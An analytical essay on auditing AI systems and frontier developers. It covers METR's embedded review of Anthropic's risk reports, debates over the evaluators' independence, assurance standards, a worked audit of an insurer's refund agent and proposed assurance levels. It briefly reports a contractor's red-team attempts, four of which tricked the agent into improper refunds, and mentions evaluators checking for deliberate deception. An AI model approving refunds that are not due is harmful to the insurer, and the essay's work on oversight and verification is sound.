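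Any of the six companies could address most of this on its own. Its board committee could publish a page giving the assessor's name, the scope of the assessment, the parts of the company it excludes, and all other business between the company and the assessor. A generalist internal auditor could prepare that page in a day or two.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has opened itself to outside assessors more than any other frontier developer. For about a year METR had reviewed parts of its risk reports, which set out how dangerous the company thinks its models are. The older terms were restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers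 changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic announced a different arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A METR team now has what Anthropic calls employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in Japanese that they can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

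METR will publish its results and Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR described the terms more fully in its November publications. Anthropic may redact non-public information, and METR may tell readers that it did so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was removed. This last right is valuable because readers of a redacted report can usually see that text has been removed but cannot tell whether the conclusion depends on it.

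Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, including how tests of them go wrong, and to hold no equity in the company. It works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

### What METR found in the risk reports

METR's reviews are the best available test of what experts add, because Anthropic's process for producing its risk reports looks respectable. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes sections on governance, review and redaction. The report also includes a review by Claude of its assessment of misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend), though Claude, as Anthropic's own model, is far from an independent reviewer.

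In a February report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model, or any weaker one, automating research. METR (2026) considered the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and pointed out that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

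The August finding concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI accelerates AI research, dangerous capabilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

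The difference of 0.03 was trivial, but the wording mattered because the public read a firm denial where the company's own staff were unsure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

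Would a generalist have found any of this?

| METR's finding | What it took | Could a generalist with the same access do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A missing survey answer counted as "no" | Recounting the answers | Yes |
| The public wording is firmer than the private wording | Reading both versions | Yes |
| The survey says little about risk | Knowledge of survey design and of how people misjudge AI's help | Partly |
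| An indicator implies an acceleration of 1.97 | Knowing which indicator matters and how to convert it | Probably not |
| Progress is about twice as fast as before | Benchmark statistics and a feel for AI research | No |

A review of the process would probably have missed all five problems. The reviewer would have confirmed that the right people drafted the report, executives approved it, METR read it and it came out on time. An auditor who traced the ten most important sentences in the public report to their sources would have found the first two problems. This is routine work for anyone who has checked an annual report against the ledger, and it requires access much more than expertise.

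The last row of the table comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which no generalist could have produced. Between 12 August and 29 October, the researchers studied internal training data and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

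Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. Even experts with excellent access could only give a wide range, so a board should distrust anyone who offers it a single number.

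An auditor who relied on interviews might have reported a very different figure. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Brinsa adds that setting up experiments faster does not remove the wait for a training run.

METR worked entirely from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Its method was close to that of an ordinary audit, except that the assessors knew which records to request.

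Generalist auditors can still check whether a developer reviewed each new model before most employees gained access to it. The timing matters because employees can use the model to help build its successor once they have access. Anthropic's August report also has a section on this review. For every model from the past year, auditors could compare the date of the review with the date staff could first use the model.

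### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. The post is polemical and makes poorly supported accusations of bad faith, but several of its objections are serious.

The first concerns METR's social and financial ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal for research on this scale. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR grew. More recently, METR received $10 million through a programme that Coefficient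 Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

METR's published work is the best answer to doubts about its independence. It called the evidence in the February report inadequate, and in November it said publicly that the August report had been too reassuring. US bank supervisors judge validators' independence by their actions and outcomes, and METR does fairly well on that test. The test is weaker here because METR has so far agreed each time with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. METR may have been right to agree, but nobody yet knows what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic should stop using a model.

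It is also unfair to expect METR to meet a standard that other auditors fail. Internal auditors draw their whole salary from the company they examine, and accounting firms depend on clients' fees. Those professions manage the conflict with rules, such as a ban on auditing a relative's work and a board that controls the auditor's dismissal. METR could adopt similar rules, such as keeping anyone with close friends at Anthropic off the team of six. It could also pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which is one of Gyges's own suggestions.

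Gyges also objects that METR is too small. With about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, METR cannot watch everything the company does, but six people can assess a risk report. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that embedded evaluators verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Six people could not do all of this. Much of it is control testing, which would be a poor use of METR's researchers. Internal auditors could take over the checks on commitments and incident records.

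The strongest objection to embedding METR's evaluators at Anthropic is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR's staff know this and might soften a finding to keep their access, without consciously deciding to. However, Anthropic publicized the arrangement, so ending it after a critical report would embarrass the company.

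Financial auditors have a partial remedy. When a listed company in the US dismisses its auditor, it must disclose the dismissal and any recent disagreements with the auditor, who can respond publicly. A developer could write the same duty into its contract with an evaluator. This would add no burden as long as the two sides got along.

Redaction is harder to solve. METR could share its main conclusions in November, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive.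 His reason is plausible, since a safety-minded company should not publish methods for speeding up AI research, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason.

A reader who is neither a competitor nor a member of the public could see the full version. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. The trust could ask a second evaluator to read the redacted evidence and state whether it supports METR's conclusions. An internal auditor could list every redaction with the reason for it and send the doubtful ones to the trust.

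### Comparing the assessors

By the end of December, the six signatories will presumably have chosen among accounting firms, certifiers and groups like METR, each of which lacks something that another has.

| | Internal auditors | Accounting firms | Technical evaluators such as METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Governance and controls; testing models only if they hire for it | Evidence, criteria and reporting; they often buy in the testing | Testing models and interpreting the results; less practice in auditing controls |
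| Access | In principle everything, all year round | Whatever the contract covers | Whatever the developer grants, which at Anthropic is a great deal |
| Independence | Employees whom the board protects | The client pays, but professional rules apply | No fees at METR, but free use of models, social ties and no professional regulator |
| Duty to report | To the board, seldom to the public | To the people named in the engagement | None in law; METR has a right to publish, subject to redaction |

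No single kind of expertise is enough. A developer that hires a large accounting firm to review its policies will meet the accord's deadline but learn little about its models. One that brings in only researchers may get an excellent analysis of a benchmark, but nobody will have checked who can switch off the monitoring. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

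The work should be divided according to what each group does well. Internal auditors would check access, escalation and compliance with the safety framework throughout the year, and trace the main claims in each risk report to their sources. Technical evaluators would judge whether the tests and estimates behind those claims are sound. An accounting firm adds less, but it can check that the evaluators had the access and freedom the company claims. The board committee should receive all the reports unedited.

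### California's approach

Unlike all these assessors, a state has authority that a developer cannot revoke. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind it. The law lets developers design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence for it so that government bodies can verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

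As passed, SB 53 did not require an outside audit, so much depends on how California implements verification. The state must decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their published frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to strengthen the supply of evaluators and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

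The level of detail in a published framework will matter most to internal auditors. Publication gives them criteria that management cannot quietly change, but they can test only specific commitments. A generalist can check every case under a rule that two named executives must approve any internal use of a new model, but cannot test a statement that the company "takes security seriously". A state that required such specific commitments would make the auditors' work much easier, although these checks would not show whether the executives were right to approve.

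California will need its own experts to read what the companies send, and it is competing with those companies to hire them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its 13 writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another of the writers now works at the California Office of Emergency Services.

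## Which assurance statements a generalist can support

Some directors will read little of an internal auditor's work beyond the conclusion she signs at the end. If she words it too broadly, she can mislead them even if she did every check properly.

### What the rules require before anyone signs

The IIA's *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, require an engagement conclusion to summarize the results against the audit's objectives and management's objectives. The conclusion must also give the auditor's judgement of the findings' overall significance. In an assurance engagement, the auditor judges whether the processes she examined are effective, and must acknowledge it when they are. A chief audit executive who gives a conclusion on a whole business unit must also state the criteria, scope, period and any reliance on other people's work.

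The IIA's rules do not require an assurance statement to have an expiry date. They also allow an auditor to rate the controls over an AI system "satisfactory" without naming the version she examined.

The IAASB's rules for accounting firms are more useful here because they apply before the work starts. A firm may accept an assurance engagement only if certain preconditions hold and its team is competent, and any of these requirements can go unmet when the engagement involves AI.

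| What the IAASB requires | How it can fail for AI |
|---|---|
| A subject that people can identify and measure consistently | "The agent's judgement" means something different to each reader |
| Suitable criteria | "Behaves responsibly" is too vague to test |
| Evidence the auditor can expect to get | The vendor keeps logs for only a week |
| Competence, both in the team and in the person who signs | Nobody can tell whether the test cases were too easy |
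| A rational purpose | Management offers up the one system with a good record |

When the law requires a firm to do the work even though a precondition is not met, the firm is not allowed to cite the standard in its report.

When a precondition fails, the IAASB mostly bars auditors from offering weaker assurance instead of declining. A subject that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance. An auditor who has accepted a reasonable assurance engagement may not switch to limited assurance because she could not get enough evidence. So if there are no criteria for "safe", she can sign neither "the agent is safe" nor the weaker "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the agent is unsafe".

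### Six kinds of statement

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on assurance, gives the example of a charity whose AI agent can read donor records and send emails. The charity runs 10,000 tests and the agent never leaks a donor's details. Someone might make four different claims from this result: that nobody saw a leak in those tests, that the agent passed the test suite, that it will not leak in real use, and that it cannot leak. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before, and people often move from the weakest to the strongest without noticing.

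An auditor's statements about AI can be graded in a similar way, by the evidence and skill behind them.

| Statement | Evidence | Who can sign | Level of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | The document and the minutes that record its approval | A generalist alone | Reasonable |
| A control is well designed | A walk-through and attempts to get around it | A generalist alone for a payment limit; with a specialist if the control is itself a model | Reasonable |
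| The control operated through a period | Complete records for the period, or a proper sample | A generalist alone | Reasonable |
| A specialist did a test as described | The plan, the logs, the version and every result, including dropped cases | A generalist alone | Reasonable |
| The system met a stated limit in stated tests | All of that, plus sound test cases, grading and statistics | Usually a generalist with a specialist | Reasonable for those tests, but not for all future use |
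| The system is safe | No evidence could be enough | Nobody | None |

The statements that are easiest to support tend to be the least useful. A board learns very little from hearing that a policy exists.

A generalist usually needs help to go from saying "the specialist did the test as described" to saying "the system met the limit". She can confirm from the logs that the contractor ran every case on the right version, but not whether the cases were too easy or the grader too lenient.

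Even a specialist cannot support the statement "the system is safe", because nobody can list every harm that "safe" covers. If a company defines "safe" as meeting five numerical limits, the auditor should state those limits instead of using the word.

Some claims about what an agent cannot do are easier to support than claims about what it will do. If the payment software blocks any refund over £500, a generalist can test the limit by trying to refund £501, then sign off on the result. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, she can't sign off on the same evidence, because the model may not always follow them. She should find out what enforces a limit before she writes about it.

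### An insurer's refund agent

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to refund premiums when customers cancel their policies. From July to September 2026, version 3.2 of the agent handled 12,000 requests. It approved 9,000, refused 600 and passed 2,400 to staff. The payment software blocks any refund over £500 unless a person has approved it, and it pays refunds only to the account that paid the premium.

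The operations director would like the audit report to contain five statements.

| Draft statement | Can a generalist sign it? |
|---|---|
| "From July to September 2026, the insurer paid no agent-handled refund over £500 without a person's approval." | Yes, alone |
| "Staff carefully review every request the agent passes to them." | Not as worded |
| "The agent's refunds are accurate." | Not as worded |
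| "Nobody can trick the agent into approving a refund." | No |
| "The agent is safe and treats customers fairly." | No |

To test the £500 limit, the auditor matches every refund in the quarter to its approval and tries to exceed the limit in a test copy of the software. If she finds no exceptions, she can sign the draft with reasonable assurance.

The records show that staff made a decision on all 2,400 requests, but not how carefully they read them. She can sign this instead, also with reasonable assurance:

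> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, an authorised member of staff recorded a decision on each of the 2,400 requests that version 3.2 of the refund agent passed on, as the refund procedure of 1 May 2026 requires. We did not test whether the decisions were right. We do not offer this as evidence about current practice after 31 March 2027, or after any earlier change to the procedure.

"Accurate" needs a number and a definition. The board has set a limit of 2 percent on overpayments, so the auditor recalculates 600 approved refunds, drawn at random, and finds five overpayments. That is 0.8 percent of the sample, with a 95 percent upper limit of about 1.7 percent for the quarter. She can write:

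> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, version 3.2 of the refund agent kept overpayments within the board's limit of 2 percent of approved refunds. An overpayment is a refund more than £5 above the amount due under the refund rules of 1 May 2026. We recalculated 600 of the 9,000 approved refunds and found five overpayments. We did not examine underpayments or the 600 requests the agent refused. This result is not evidence about refunds made after 31 March 2027, or after any earlier change to the model, its instructions or the refund rules.

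This case is easier than most because the refund rules give one right amount, which anyone who knows the rules can recalculate. A statistician should still check the upper limit. With seven overpayments instead of five, the limit would have exceeded 2 percent, and the auditor could not have signed.

No amount of testing would support the claim that nobody can trick the agent. But the insurer did hire a contractor to try, and the auditor can report what happened:

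> In October 2026 a contractor made 300 attempts, based on 60 different stories, to get version 3.2 of the refund agent to approve a refund that was not due. Four succeeded. We confirmed the version, the number of attempts and the results from the logs. We give no conclusion on other kinds of attempt or on any later version.

This is close to what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, in which they report what they did and found and leave readers to draw their own conclusions. The IAASB does not count such work as assurance. The auditor can add, with reasonable assurance, that every refund in the quarter went to the account that paid the premium. The board probably learns more about its exposure to fraud from that statement than from the 300 attempts.

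The last draft has no criteria for "safe" or "fairly". The insurer could measure one kind of fairness by comparing refusal rates between groups of customers, but it has not done so. The honest replacement is short:

> We give no conclusion on whether version 3.2 of the refund agent is safe. As of 30 November 2026, nobody had tested whether it refuses some groups of customers more often than others.

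The operations director may want to cut this, but the audit committee needs it more than anything else in the report.

The IIA still requires the auditor to conclude whether the controls are effective. A single "satisfactory" rating at the top of the report would undo most of her careful wording. The IAASB lets accountants conclude separately on each part of a subject, at different levels of assurance, and word a qualified conclusion with "except for". She could borrow both ideas and write that the controls over approved refunds were effective in the quarter, except that nobody checks the requests the agent refuses.

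### What readers take from a narrow report

Accountants have worried for decades that readers expect too much from an audit. According to Pierce and Kilcommins, Liggio introduced the term "audit expectations gap" in 1974 for the difference between how accountants expect to perform and how users of financial statements expect them to perform. In 1987 Tweedie wrote that the public wanted auditors to be a burglar alarm against fraud, a radar station for future insolvency and a safety net.

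The accountancy body ACCA found little evidence that the gap has narrowed. One reason is that the public can come to expect more as auditors become able to do more. AI auditors will probably face the same problem. A board that receives a figure for overpayments this year may well assume next year that someone has also measured fairness.

Readers also have trouble with levels of assurance. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, and auditors, who averaged 8.7 years of experience. Each participant considered a company's disclosure about its water management, which came with either limited or reasonable assurance, and rated how confident they were that it was fairly stated.

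| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Students, limited or reasonable assurance | Significantly less confident with limited assurance |
| Students and auditors, limited assurance | Students more confident than auditors |
| Students and auditors, reasonable assurance | No gap |

The students noticed the difference between the levels but did not adjust enough for it. This held for both reporting approaches in the experiment. The experiment concerned water management, which is very different from AI. Directors have usually read more audit reports than MBA students have, and the experienced auditors' confidence is a benchmark that could itself be wrong. Still, most directors have read few reports on AI agents, and they could easily make the same mistake.

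A standard disclaimer may not be enough to prevent it. The IAASB already requires limited assurance reports to state that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance, and Bhaskar and colleagues note that these reports typically contain such a warning. Teaching readers seems to help somewhat. In an experiment, Nazri Fadzly and Ahmad (2004), in *Audit expectation gap*, found that reading material corrected some of the misconceptions Malaysian investors had about audits.

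The insurer's auditor can test her report by giving the draft to two directors and asking them whether it covers refused requests, whether it will still hold after the vendor updates the model, and what could still go wrong. If either director gets an answer wrong, she should rewrite the first page.

### Assurance levels for frontier developers

It is even easier to conclude too much from a report on a frontier developer, because the company has many models and the auditor may have examined only one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls it an abstraction error to draw conclusions about a company from one of its parts. For example, a developer might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, poorly guarded. Thieves who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

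Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an AI auditing institute launched in January 2026 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). The table gives the group's estimates from January 2026, and they stress that the costs are very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Evidence | When reachable | Cost |
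|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of a model through an external interface, plus some internal documents | The auditors' own tests for dangerous capabilities, and interviews | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with some of the systems' inner workings, training logs, unredacted safety documents and staff | Repeats of the company's own tests, release and escalation records, and a check that the tested model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
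| AAL-3, high | Years with full access to all models, staff and decisions | Continuous monitoring, and accounts of computing use that would reveal a major hidden training run | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with surprise inspections | Tamper-evident logs and hardware checks that can expose deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

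At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what the company tells her at face value. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, but still assumes that the company isn't deceiving her. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 infeasible.

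Practice has lagged slightly behind this timetable. In September 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which is roughly the access that AAL-1 requires. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors work continuously inside developers and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. METR's autumn work at Anthropic came closer to AAL-2, with months of access to internal data and staff, but it covered a narrow set of questions.

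Secure access is becoming easier to arrange. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, according to staff at Google DeepMind. If this works at scale, a developer could not train its model on the test, and an auditor would not have to take the developer's word that it hadn't.

A generalist could do a good part of an AAL-2 audit. One of the paper's sample conclusions is that the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. A generalist can sign off on the release procedure using checklists, dates and approvals, but only a specialist can sign off on the reproduced tests.

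But Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit functions independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. That is fair if the readers are governments or the public, but a board can still use its own auditors' work. The IAASB also allows outside practitioners to use that work in an outside audit after evaluating the internal auditors' objectivity, competence and methods.

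Assurance at any of these levels goes out of date. The IAASB's rules don't require an accounting firm to keep checking after the date of its report, so nobody has to tell readers when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and be downgraded automatically after a material change. They concede that there is no agreed definition of a material change. Until there is one, a fixed expiry date like the one in the refund report is crude but workable.

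### Is partial assurance worth having?

A board that holds out for assurance that its AI is safe will get no assurance. Partial assurance is useful because it makes managers do things they would otherwise put off. Before anyone could report on the refund agent's overpayments, the insurer had to define an overpayment, set a limit and keep its records for a quarter. Managers also tend to fix problems before an auditor writes them down. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to correct faults before publication, and argue that even AAL-1 gives readers meaningful evidence compared with a company's own assessment.

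The argument against partial assurance is that it can reassure people more than it should. The investor group Ceres, quoted by Bhaskar and colleagues, argues that limited assurance on sustainability reports "may convey a false sense of comfort". Companies also tend to choose the cheaper level when they can. The vast majority of large US companies that buy assurance on these reports buy only limited assurance, and AI developers could easily do the same.

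Audits also do not always make organisations behave better. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is New York's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Both sides have a point, and the evidence doesn't settle the argument because Bhaskar and colleagues measured readers' confidence, not whether companies behaved better. Much probably depends on who chooses the subject. A report on a narrow subject is useful if the board chose the subject because it worries about that risk, but the board may be better off without the report if management chose the subject because the answer would be good.

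Under the IAASB's test, an accountant whose engagement covers only part of a subject considers whether that part is likely to meet readers' needs, and whether the company has left out something more important with worse results. At the insurer, the obvious candidate is the 600 refusals, since a customer wrongly refused a refund loses more than the insurer loses on a £6 overpayment. A claims handler checking 120 cases a day would need a week to check them all. The auditor should ask for that week before her report on the approved refunds goes to the board.
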